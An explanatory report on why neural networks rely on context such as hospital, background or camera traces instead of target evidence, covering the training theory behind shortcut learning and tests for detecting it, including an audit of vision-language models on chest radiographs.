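# When neural networks rely on context instead of the evidence in the input

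## What counts as evidence in the input, and what counts as context?

A neural network uses a large set of numerical weights to turn an input, such as a photograph, a scan or a patient's record, into an answer. Training adjusts these weights until the network's answers fit a collection of labelled examples. Because training checks only the answers, the network can reach them in different ways. A network that answers "cow" may take a bottom-up route, starting from features of the animal itself, such as its shape, or a top-down route, starting from whatever makes a cow likely, such as a meadow.

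The context in a chest radiograph can include signs of where it was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined radiographs taken with portable machines at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, some on the inpatient wards and some in the emergency department. On the wards, 41.1% of cases had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with distinctive lettering and inverted greys, so that air looked white. A convolutional network (CNN), a standard type of network for images, learned to tell the departments apart and classified all 6,254 test images correctly.

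A ward radiograph therefore carries two kinds of information about pneumonia. A hazy patch in the lung is target evidence, a feature of the input produced by the thing to be recognised, in this case the infection. The grey scale and the lettering are context, which is information that changes how likely an answer is although the thing to be recognised did not produce it. They depend on where the patient was lying, and patients who lie there have pneumonia more often. The experiment shows only that a network can read this context from the pixels. Zech and colleagues trained their network to name departments, so finding out whether a pneumonia detector relies on the same cues would need a separate test.

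An input can contain evidence of the target without its usual context, or the context without the evidence. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that miss a cow standing in plain view on a beach, away from its usual surroundings. They also mention the reverse error, in which a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

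### Two senses of "top-down"

Psychologists and neuroscientists used "bottom-up" and "top-down" long before anyone applied the terms to image classifiers, but they never agreed on what the terms mean. Rauss and Pourtois (2013) reviewed the literature in *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* and concluded that one author's top-down may well be another's bottom-up. Two of the meanings they list are easy to confuse when discussing neural networks. The first defines top-down by wiring, as signals that travel from the higher levels of a hierarchy, which hold summaries of the whole scene, to the lower levels, which hold local detail. The second defines it by where the information comes from, so any effect of an expectation on the answer counts, whatever path it takes.

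Islah, Etter and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity*, built a network with top-down wiring. They generated handwritten digits halfway between two classes. Each artificial neuron had one compartment for the image and another for a top-down signal that indicated a class. This signal could amplify the neuron's response to the image but could not start a response alone. Accuracy on the ambiguous digits was 46.3% without the signal and 98.5% when the signal matched. When the digit was clear and the signal contradicted it, accuracy was still 96.0%, so the network had not simply learned to follow the signal.

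Ordinary image classifiers have no such descending connections. They are feedforward, meaning that information passes from the input to the answer one layer at a time and never goes back. For this reason, Gallagher, Tang and Tu (2015), in *What Happened to My Dog in That Network*, called the deep-learning practice of the time fundamentally bottom-up and thought that top-down information played little part in CNNs. This is a fair description of the wiring, but such networks can still use expectation, because the meadow is part of the picture and the same upward pass that detects horns and hooves can also detect grass.

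Like neural networks, people use scene context. *Contextual guidance of eye movements and attention in real-world scenes* (Torralba, Oliva and colleagues, 2006) models where people look when they search a scene. The model has two feedforward pathways that run in parallel from the same pixels. One computes local features, and the other computes statistics of the whole image.

Expectations can also be built into the bottom-up pathway. Rauss and Pourtois describe an experiment by Tse and Cavanagh, who showed people a Chinese character one stroke at a time. American participants saw the last stroke sweep from right to left, while most Chinese participants saw it sweep from left to right, as it is written. Tse and Cavanagh suggested that knowledge might have altered the circuitry that groups the strokes, in which case a top-down influence would act in a bottom-up manner. Their conjecture about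 brains is close to a literal description of training a feedforward network, which changes only the weights of the bottom-up pass. In this sense, reliance on context is top-down regardless of how the network is wired.

### Adding evidence to expectation

Bayes' rule says how the two kinds of information ought to combine. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Write Y for "this patient has pneumonia", E for the target evidence and C for the context. Then:

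log [P(Y | E, C) / P(not Y | E, C)] = log [P(E | Y) / P(E | not Y)] + log [P(Y | C) / P(not Y | C)]

The posterior log-odds equal the log likelihood ratio of the target evidence plus the prior log-odds given the context. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. The prior is the probability of an answer given the context alone.

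Suppose that a hazy patch is ten times as common in radiographs with pneumonia as in radiographs without. (The ten is invented, but the prevalences that follow are real.) Zech and colleagues also had images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), where 1.2% carried a pneumonia label, against 34.2% across all the Mount Sinai images. The patch adds 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, to the log-odds of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai the prior log-odds are −0.65, so the sum is 1.65 and the probability of pneumonia is 84%. At the NIH the prior log-odds are −4.41, so the sum is −2.11 and the probability is only 11%. Changing the hospital shifts the log-odds as much as a finding 43 times as common with pneumonia as without. Some of that gap reflects how radiologists write reports, since the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility.

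The formula assumes conditional independence, which means that the patch must be equally common in every context among patients who have pneumonia, and likewise among patients who do not. This assumption can easily fail. Fluid in the lungs also clouds a radiograph, and it appears in the labels of 16.9% of the Mount Sinai images and 2.1% of the NIH ones. A cloudy patch should therefore be weaker evidence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, and a single likelihood ratio for both hospitals will be wrong. The exact rule replaces P(E | Y) with P(E | Y, C), so the strength of the evidence can depend on the context.

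Torralba, in *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency* (2001), set up object detection this way and made the same simplification. He called the simplification convenient when the description of the object, including its position, size and pose, already settles what it will look like. Confusingly, he called the likelihood term "top-down", because knowing what a car looks like is also knowledge that a viewer brings. He then tested how well the prior works on its own. He reduced each picture to 60 numbers that describe its overall structure, without picking out any object, and used them to predict whether people, furniture, vehicles or trees were present. The predictions were right for 81% of the test scenes. Accuracy rose to 95% when the system answered only where it was confident, which it was for at least half of the pictures in each category.

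These figures probably overstate slightly how useful the context is. The 60 numbers describe the whole picture, including the target, so they contain some evidence from the target itself. Torralba also did not report how often always guessing the more common answer would have been right.

Independence also fails when a model's score already reflects the prior. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) simulated a doctor who combines an image-only fracture model's output with what is known about the patient, wrongly treating the two as independent. The image model had already picked up some information about the patient's traits from the pixels, so the combination counted that information twice. It had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that received the image and the patient data together.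 AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The loss is small, but AUC depends only on the ranking, and counting a patient's age twice can make the predicted probability badly wrong while hardly changing the order of the patients.

### Where context comes from

The most familiar source of context is the target's surroundings within the input. *Priming Neural Networks* (2017) divides this context into global and local. Global context belongs to the whole scene, such as its layout, the imaging conditions, or what the previous frame of a video showed. Local context is what lies next to the object and how the two are related in meaning. Surroundings are useful when the target is hard to see. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a car wheel that no detector could identify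 from local features alone but that can be identified once the rest of the car is in view.

Traces of how the input was collected are harder to notice because people rarely look for them. Badgeley and colleagues tried to predict 20 variables from hip radiographs and did better than chance on every one. They predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had ordered the image as high priority with an AUC of 0.79, about the same as for the fracture itself (0.78). Scanner model and image priority are care-process variables, meaning facts about how staff delivered care, as is the hour when a blood test was ordered. Health records often store such facts in separate columns that can be deleted, but in a radiograph they are mixed into the same pixels as the bone.

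Context also includes expectations stored in the network's weights. *Expectation and attention increase the integration of top-down and bottom-up signals* (2019) defines expectation in this sense as the conditional probability of an event, and distinguishes it from attention, which concerns how much the event matters to the observer's goals. The weights always hold the associations that make a meadow or a scanner informative, but a stored expectation can also affect the output when the input contains no cue. If a third of the training images showed pneumonia, a network can give pneumonia a probability of about a third when an image is too blurred to diagnose. Geirhos and colleagues cite captioning networks that produce a plausible caption without using the picture.

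In work on language models, "context" often means the prompt, the text that the model receives. In this report, the prompt is input, and it can contain both target evidence and context. If a user pastes in a contract and asks when it expires, the clause with the date is target evidence. A phrase in the question that hints at a date is context, and so is the model's stored knowledge that contracts of this type usually run for a year. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can combine all of these with an image.

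### The boundary depends on the question

Whether a pixel or a record entry counts as evidence or context depends on the task. The body of a car is evidence when the task is to find the car, but context when the task is to find a wheel. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that what counts as an object also depends on the context and the task, and that even a tree, a hole or a river is hard to define formally. If an object has no fixed boundary, then what counts as its surroundings isn't fixed either.

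Whether a patient's age is evidence or context depends on the question. Old people break their hips more often, so age changes the probability that a radiograph shows a fracture. It is still context when a radiologist asks whether this bone is broken, because age is not a feature that a fracture produces. When the question is who is likely to break a hip in the coming year, there is no fracture yet to produce any features. Age and medical history count as evidence for that forecast because the question is about them. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) reports a model for this task that uses Swedish national registry data on 3.5 million adults aged 50 and over, with no assessment of the patient, and reaches an AUC of 0.89 at one year.

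Detecting a fracture on a radiograph and estimating fracture risk from a patient's age and circumstances are easy to confuse, because models for the two tasks can have similar AUCs and run in the same hospital's software. A model sold for reading radiographs may score respectably even if it actually estimates risk instead. It will do worst on the patients for whom the radiograph matters most: young patients with a fracture and old patients without one.

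### Shortcuts, and internal and external tests

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on new pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

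A shortcut can use evidence from the target itself rather than context. The number of white pixels in a moon is target evidence, but a rule that uses it fails when the sizes change. Geirhos and colleagues also show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. Texture is as much a part of the animal as shape is, so it is target evidence too. A rule that uses context is a shortcut only if the link between the context and the answer fails in cases that matter.

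In medicine, researchers usually look for such a break with an external test, which uses cases from hospitals that did not supply the training data. An internal test uses unseen cases from the hospitals that did. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on the internal test and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. The Indiana figure has a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

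The internal figure is odd because the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. The combined test set can be easier than either part because AUC measures how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the full dataset, about 91% of the positive cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative cases from the NIH. In nearly three out of four random pairs, the positive is therefore a Mount Sinai image and the negative an NIH image, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

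External tests can miss a model's reliance on context. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to give a higher probability of pneumonia to any radiograph from a portable scanner, which many hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Because the practice is common, this rule might carry over from site to site and pass every external test. It would then not count as a shortcut by the definition above, but it would still give the doctor who ordered the portable scan no new information about the lung.

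## Why does ordinary training teach a network to use context?

A network does not have to malfunction to use context. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose that a share p of all the inputs that look exactly alike show a cow, and that the network gives "cow" the probability q. Its average loss on these inputs is

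−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. The loss is lowest when the output equals the true share among inputs that match in every respect, including the meadow. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call this target the Bayes-optimal predictor of the training distribution. In the notation of Bayes' rule, training aims at P(Y | E, C) and not at P(Y | E). The two are equal only if the context adds nothing once the target evidence is known.

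### When the background predicts better than the object

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, and the two are equally common. The object cue agrees with the label in 80% of the images and the background cue in 90%, and the cues are independent given the label. On its own, the object cue gives odds of 4 to 1 (80 to 20) that it is right, and the background cue gives odds of 9 to 1 (90 to 10). When the cues agree, the odds are 36 to 1 that they are right. They conflict in 26% of the images, where the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of the background. The most accurate classifier therefore follows the background whenever the cues conflict, and it is right 90% of the time.

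| Cues used | Accuracy in training conditions | Average loss in training conditions | Accuracy when the background is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |
| Background only | 90% | 0.33 | 50% |
| Both | 90% | 0.25 | 50% |

Adding the object cue to the background cue never changes the classifier's answer, but it lowers the loss because the classifier can be more confident when the cues agree and less confident when they don't. If the background then becomes uninformative, the classifier still follows it and its accuracy falls to 50%, while the object cue alone would still give 80%. Its confidence is also badly wrong, so its average loss rises to 0.88, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving each answer a 50% probability.

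Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, has almost the same structure. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on these images. It reached 91.1% on the training set and 23.7% on a test set where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A network that used colour alone would have scored 10% on the test, so shape had some influence. A network trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0%. The test reverses the colours, which is a harsher change than making them uninformative. The first network's training accuracy is higher than colour alone could give even in the more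 favourable part of the data, which suggests that it also memorised some images.

Using context this way helps as long as conditions stay the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on a spurious cue and its test loss, so the dependence can improve predictions on data like the training data. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a network cannot determine from such data which rule its designers intended.

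### When the target evidence is already enough

In a clear photograph, the animal is usually enough to identify it. Puli and colleagues study tasks like this, such as naming the colour of someone's hair, where one feature of the input fully determines the label. Context then adds no information, so P(Y | E, C) = P(Y | E), and a network could reduce its loss to zero using the target evidence alone.

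Networks still use context in these tasks. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a standard network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on its worst group. The rarest group, blond men, made up 0.85% of the training images. The loss function's target can't explain this failure, because hair colour determines the label for both men and women. The cause must be how training gets from a limited number of examples to a set of weights. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and several theories try to explain which weights this produces.

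### Simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough for perfect accuracy.

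To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled them between examples. Shuffling the simple first number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference. When they removed the first number and trained again, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the banded numbers were not too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that stacked a handwritten zero on a photograph of a car, or a one on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

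The first steps of training suggest why. A three-band number has one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Examples on the left push the network's weight for this number one way, and examples on the right push it back, so the changes largely cancel. For the simple number, every example pushes in the same direction. Shah and colleagues proved that training a network with one hidden layer drives the test error close to zero by relying on the simple number, while the weights on a three-band number barely move from their starting values.

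This bias can lower accuracy even when conditions do not change. In another version of the data, a network using only the simple number could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the other numbers, now with seven bands, could still reach 100%. The networks again used only the simple number and scored 94% to 95% on new examples.

Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that this line of work used partly artificial data because it had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. It isn't clear how to count the cuts that separate a meadow from a beach, so the idea that backgrounds are simpler than animals remains a hypothesis. Puli and colleagues also object that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training but does not explain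 why they fail to learn the better feature later.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, in which the most frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones, could explain why learning stops. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed a theory of it for cross-entropy loss.

How much a network learns from an example depends on the example's margin, m, which in a two-class task is the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label. The loss on the example is log(1 + e^−m), and the size of its gradient with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m). An untrained network has a margin of about 0, where the gradient is 0.5. Suppose the network learns to detect grass first, and grass alone raises the margin of a typical cow picture to 4. The gradient is then 0.018, about 28 times smaller. This gradient scales the picture's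 update to every weight, including those that might have learned the cow's shape. Pictures of cows on beaches still produce large gradients, but there are few of them.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the result with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks every best move. Once a network trained on the book can predict the moves by finding the arrows, it makes no more errors from which it could learn chess. They argue that the harm comes from never learning the game, not from learning the arrows.

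They also produced the effect in a small experiment with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual regularisation methods did not make the network use the vertical coordinate too.

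Their theorem shows that when two features are slightly mixed across the examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes, two features and extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Puli and colleagues show that one of its assumptions fails in a simple task where a model nevertheless relies on a shortcut. Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature still works on new data.

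### How easily a network can extract a feature

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) criticise this theory's notion of a feature's "strength" for mixing two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. To vary the two separately, they generated examples from two hidden features and embedded both in a list of 100 numbers. The core feature, which represents the object, predicted the label with 90% accuracy. The other feature was no more predictive, but they multiplied it by a constant, which made it more available without making it more predictive.

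Even an optimal classifier would use both features here, so Hermann and colleagues measured only how far a network's reliance on a feature exceeded the optimal amount. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones.

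In pictures, size can have the same effect as amplification. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a standard image network relied too heavily on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. In pictures of animals, the background usually covers more pixels than the animal. How available a feature is also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using the position rule that their fully connected network learned for stars and moons.

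Hermann and colleagues also tested more realistic images, using Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds and water birds appear against land or water. They kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how often the background matched the bird. As matches became more common, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Removing patches of the background, removing its colour or enlarging the bird improved accuracy on these pictures. Without these manipulations, the only evidence that backgrounds are more available would be the network's excess reliance on them, which is what availability is supposed to explain.

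In their mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence. Here a is the feature's amplification, and μ is the distance from each class average to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 80% to μ = 0.84. A background that is right 80% of the time would therefore outweigh an object cue that is right 90% of the time if the background's amplification were more than about 1.5 times the object's. The analysis approximates the behaviour of very wide networks, assumes little variation within each class, and does not predict how many errors will follow.

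Availability is also hard to measure in real data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label, so the measure did not fully separate availability from predictivity. When there were several shortcuts, the measure could also miss one that the network learned late.

### Margins and memorised exceptions

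Puli and colleagues built a task that rules out both simplicity and a shortage of information as explanations. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One number, representing the object, always equals the label (+1 or −1), so a model that used it alone would classify every example correctly. Another, representing the context, is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time in training. The other 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on a test set where the context number agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

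Many sets of weights classify such training data perfectly. With cross-entropy, gradient descent on a linear model moves towards the set with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin with the object number alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. The context number is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough and adds only 0.01 to the sum. However, this leaves the exceptions, where context points to the wrong label, with a margin of −1.

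The model can correct the exceptions by using the noise. Each exception has its own random pattern, and weights that match these patterns raise the margins of the exceptions while hardly affecting the other examples. With 100 examples, 10 of them exceptions, and 1,000 noise numbers, raising the margin of every exception by 2 adds only about 0.04 to the sum, for a total of 0.05. The weights have to be somewhat larger to absorb random disturbances, but the total stays well below 1. Using context and memorising noise therefore gives the smaller sum. But new examples have new noise, so the correction does not help with them. In the experiment, the model got about 90% of new examples right when the context agreed with the label, and about 30% when it did not.

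This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found almost no bias in linear models. That is probably because all 100 numbers in each of their inputs came from just two features, so a linear model had no independent noise it could use to memorise exceptions.

The proof by Puli and colleagues applies to linear models when the data has few exceptions, a large enough context number and enough noise. It describes the result of very long training, but in practice training often stops sooner. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues think some of these settings keep margins from growing, but their evidence is a comparison of loss curves.

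Larger networks can memorise more. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA and gave rare groups extra weight, so every group counted equally. In the group with the highest error, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of training images and 25.6% of test images. Wide networks made no training errors, but they misclassified over 60% of test images in their worst group, even though their average test error was lower than the narrowest network's.

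Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how much each network can memorise. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, and because these now carry extra weight, it has to find features that work for them too. A large network can use context for most images and memorise the rest. When exceptions are rare and context is the clearer signal, this takes less memorising than using the target evidence. Simulations supported this explanation. Larger models no longer did worse on the exceptions when the researchers replaced the context signal with noise or made exceptions as common as other examples.

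Network size only partly explains the reliance on context. Without the extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size did badly on those groups, and the linear model of Puli and colleagues had fewer parameters than training examples. In 2021, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur identified geometric properties of the training data that lead a classifier to give a shortcut some weight even when the target evidence is perfect. Puli and colleagues object that this weight need not do harm, and give an example where such a model still classifies every test case correctly.

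### Camera traces in vision encoders

A network can easily extract a cue that people can hardly see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, keep the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. An ordinary encoder trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, did keep them. From its output, a simple linear classifier identified the camera's maker, out of nine, with 23.8% accuracy. When the researchers randomly applied one of six compression settings to each image, the classifier identified the setting with 37.3% accuracy, compared with about 17% by chance.

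These traces can help with classification because people photograph different things in different ways. In a collection of about 40 million captioned web images with camera data intact, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether such correlations make networks sensitive to the traces, Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied how often images of the class received it. When the setting was unrelated to the class, the trained network's output revealed almost nothing about the setting, but it revealed more as the correlation grew. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images compressed in the same way as the training set.

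The researchers also tracked the traces through the network's layers. All the models they examined had picked up the traces strongly by the second of five blocks. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the traces faded in the deeper blocks, but they kept getting clearer when training included a strong artificial correlation between traces and labels. Early layers seem to pick up the traces with or without this correlation, which determines whether later layers keep them. Training with compression settings that correlated with the labels also made it easier to identify resizing and the camera's make from the network's output, so the network had become more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

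Stojnić and colleagues tested separately whether the traces affect the answer. They classified each image by comparing it with labelled examples, where either the examples of the correct class or those of the wrong classes had the same compression as the image. For the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two conditions. The difference was 4.2 points in a similar test with resizing and 3.5 points in one with camera type.

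These effects are small, and so is the correlation behind them. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the correlation between compression settings and classes in ImageNet is 0.047. The correlation can be much stronger when data come from hospitals that differ in how common a disease is. In the pooled radiographs of Zech and colleagues, the correlation between hospital and pneumonia label is about 0.5. Values are only roughly comparable between datasets with different numbers of categories, but Stojnić and colleagues count 0.5 as a strong correlation in their own experiments.

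## How can one tell whether a model is using context?

A strong link between context and label in the training data makes it likely that a network will use the context, but it doesn't prove that a particular model does. As with the camera traces, researchers need one test to find a cue inside a network and another to show that the cue changes the answers. They have several tests for whether a model uses context, and the weaker ones show only that context could predict the answer.

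*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), an audit of medical AI, applied most of these methods to the same questions. It tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Five were vision-language models. For comparison, two language models received the question without the image, and an image classifier received the image without the question.

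In 452 of the questions, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, so the correct answer was always yes. Another 1,400 covered 13 findings, with 50 radiographs for each where the finding was present and 50 where it was absent, plus 100 normal radiographs. The remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the radiograph, and 576 of those sentences contained a deliberate error. The target evidence is in the radiograph. The name of the finding in the question is context, because a model may tend to answer yes for some findings and no for others even without an image.

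### Context-only baselines

A context-only baseline is a predictor that receives the context but none of the target evidence. One such baseline ranked Zech and colleagues' radiographs by hospital alone. For health records, a baseline might receive only the times when staff took measurements.

In the audit, the better of the two language models answered 55.3% of all questions correctly without an image. Two of the vision-language models scored lower, at 47.9% and 46.6%. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, the language model scored 91.8%. It answered yes to 92.6% of all questions about findings, so it did well wherever yes was usually right. On the 1,400 questions with similar numbers of yes and no answers, it scored 46.4%, which is lower than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering no.

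A high baseline score means that a model could do well on the dataset without the target evidence. It doesn't show that the model under examination works that way, because the baseline is a different model, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains.

A model may still use part of its input even when the task can often be done without it. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, but a baseline that sees only the hypothesis can often guess the label from its wording. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that such a baseline got right and edited the premises so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both premises and hypotheses could still use the premise, even when the hypothesis strongly suggested the original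 label.

A low baseline score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes patterns that appear only when the two parts of the input are combined. In one group of examples, the premise describes a child smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis, that the child is crying, contradicts it. A model that was given the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, "camera", answered correctly where a hypothesis-only model failed. People in front of cameras usually smile, so "camera" hints at a contradiction, but only when the hypothesis is about crying.

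### Removing the input

A researcher can withhold the target evidence from the model itself instead of training a separate baseline. This tests the right model, but on inputs unlike any it was built for. If its answers change, the cause may be either the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness* rejects the method.

Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every radiograph with a single image of random noise, and later with a single photograph of a cat. Three of the vision-language models then answered no whenever they answered a question about a finding. They kept between 25.1% and 41.3% of their originally correct answers, all on questions where the correct answer was no. These unchanged answers don't show that the models had ignored the radiographs, because a model can answer no based on a clear lung and also answer no by default when shown a cat.

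The result also depends on how the researcher removes the image. One of these models, Qwen3-VL-32B, never answered yes when shown noise, but with no image it answered yes to 30.5% of the questions and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. Another, Gemma-4-26B, declined every question about a finding when it received no image. When shown the cat, it usually replied that it could not answer because there was no chest. Some models readily answer questions about images that nobody supplied, but this only shows how they behave without an image.

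### Matched test sets

In a matched test set, positive and negative cases have the same distribution of context, so the context cannot help separate them. The audit's 1,400 questions are matched on wording. For each finding, the model receives the same question 50 times with a radiograph that shows the finding and 50 times with one that does not.

The appropriate score here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The language model that had scored 91.8% on the questions with only positive cases scored 49.5% on this measure. The four systems that Lotfinia and colleagues classed as using the image (three vision-language models and the image classifier) scored 9.1 to 16.5 percentage points higher than that language model.

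Matching also corrects the AUC. Without an image, the language model's probabilities of "yes" still had an AUC of 0.588 over all the questions, because it gave higher probabilities to findings that were present more often. Within each finding, its AUC was exactly 0.5.

A matched set shows how well a model does without help from the matched context, but not whether the model uses that context on ordinary cases, where it is available. A lower score on the matched set than on ordinary cases suggests that it does, but may also mean that the matched cases are harder. For example, pairing hip-fracture patients with uninjured patients of the same age would remove the easy negatives along with the age cue. Matching also controls only for what the researchers chose and recorded. In the audit, patients with a finding could still differ from those without it in their other diseases, the tubes and devices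 in their chests, and how staff took the image.

### Swap tests

A swap test changes the image or its background, keeps everything else fixed, and records whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The model still receives a real image, which it does not in a removal test. Swapping also shows how individual answers respond to the change, which a matched set does not show.

Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question and exchanged the radiograph in two ways. The same-label swap used another patient's radiograph with the same label for the finding in question, so a model that had correctly said yes to pneumonia received a second patient with pneumonia. The opposite-label swap used a patient with the opposite label. Among the answers that were correct on the original radiograph, the researchers counted how many changed under each swap, and defined a score:

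swap score = share changed under the opposite-label swap − share changed under the same-label swap

The swap specificity premium is the percentage of answers that change when a radiograph is swapped for one with the opposite label, minus the percentage that change when it is swapped for one with the same label. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 because neither swap changes its answers. A model that answers by tossing a coin also scores 0 because half of its answers change under each swap. A perfect model changes every answer under the opposite-label swap and none under the same-label swap, so it scores 100. The score also equals sensitivity (accuracy on positive cases) plus specificity (accuracy on negative cases) minus 1 on the replacement radiographs, expressed as a percentage, because a changed answer after an opposite-label swap, or an unchanged one after a same-label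 swap, is correct for the new radiograph.

| System | Input | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
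| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
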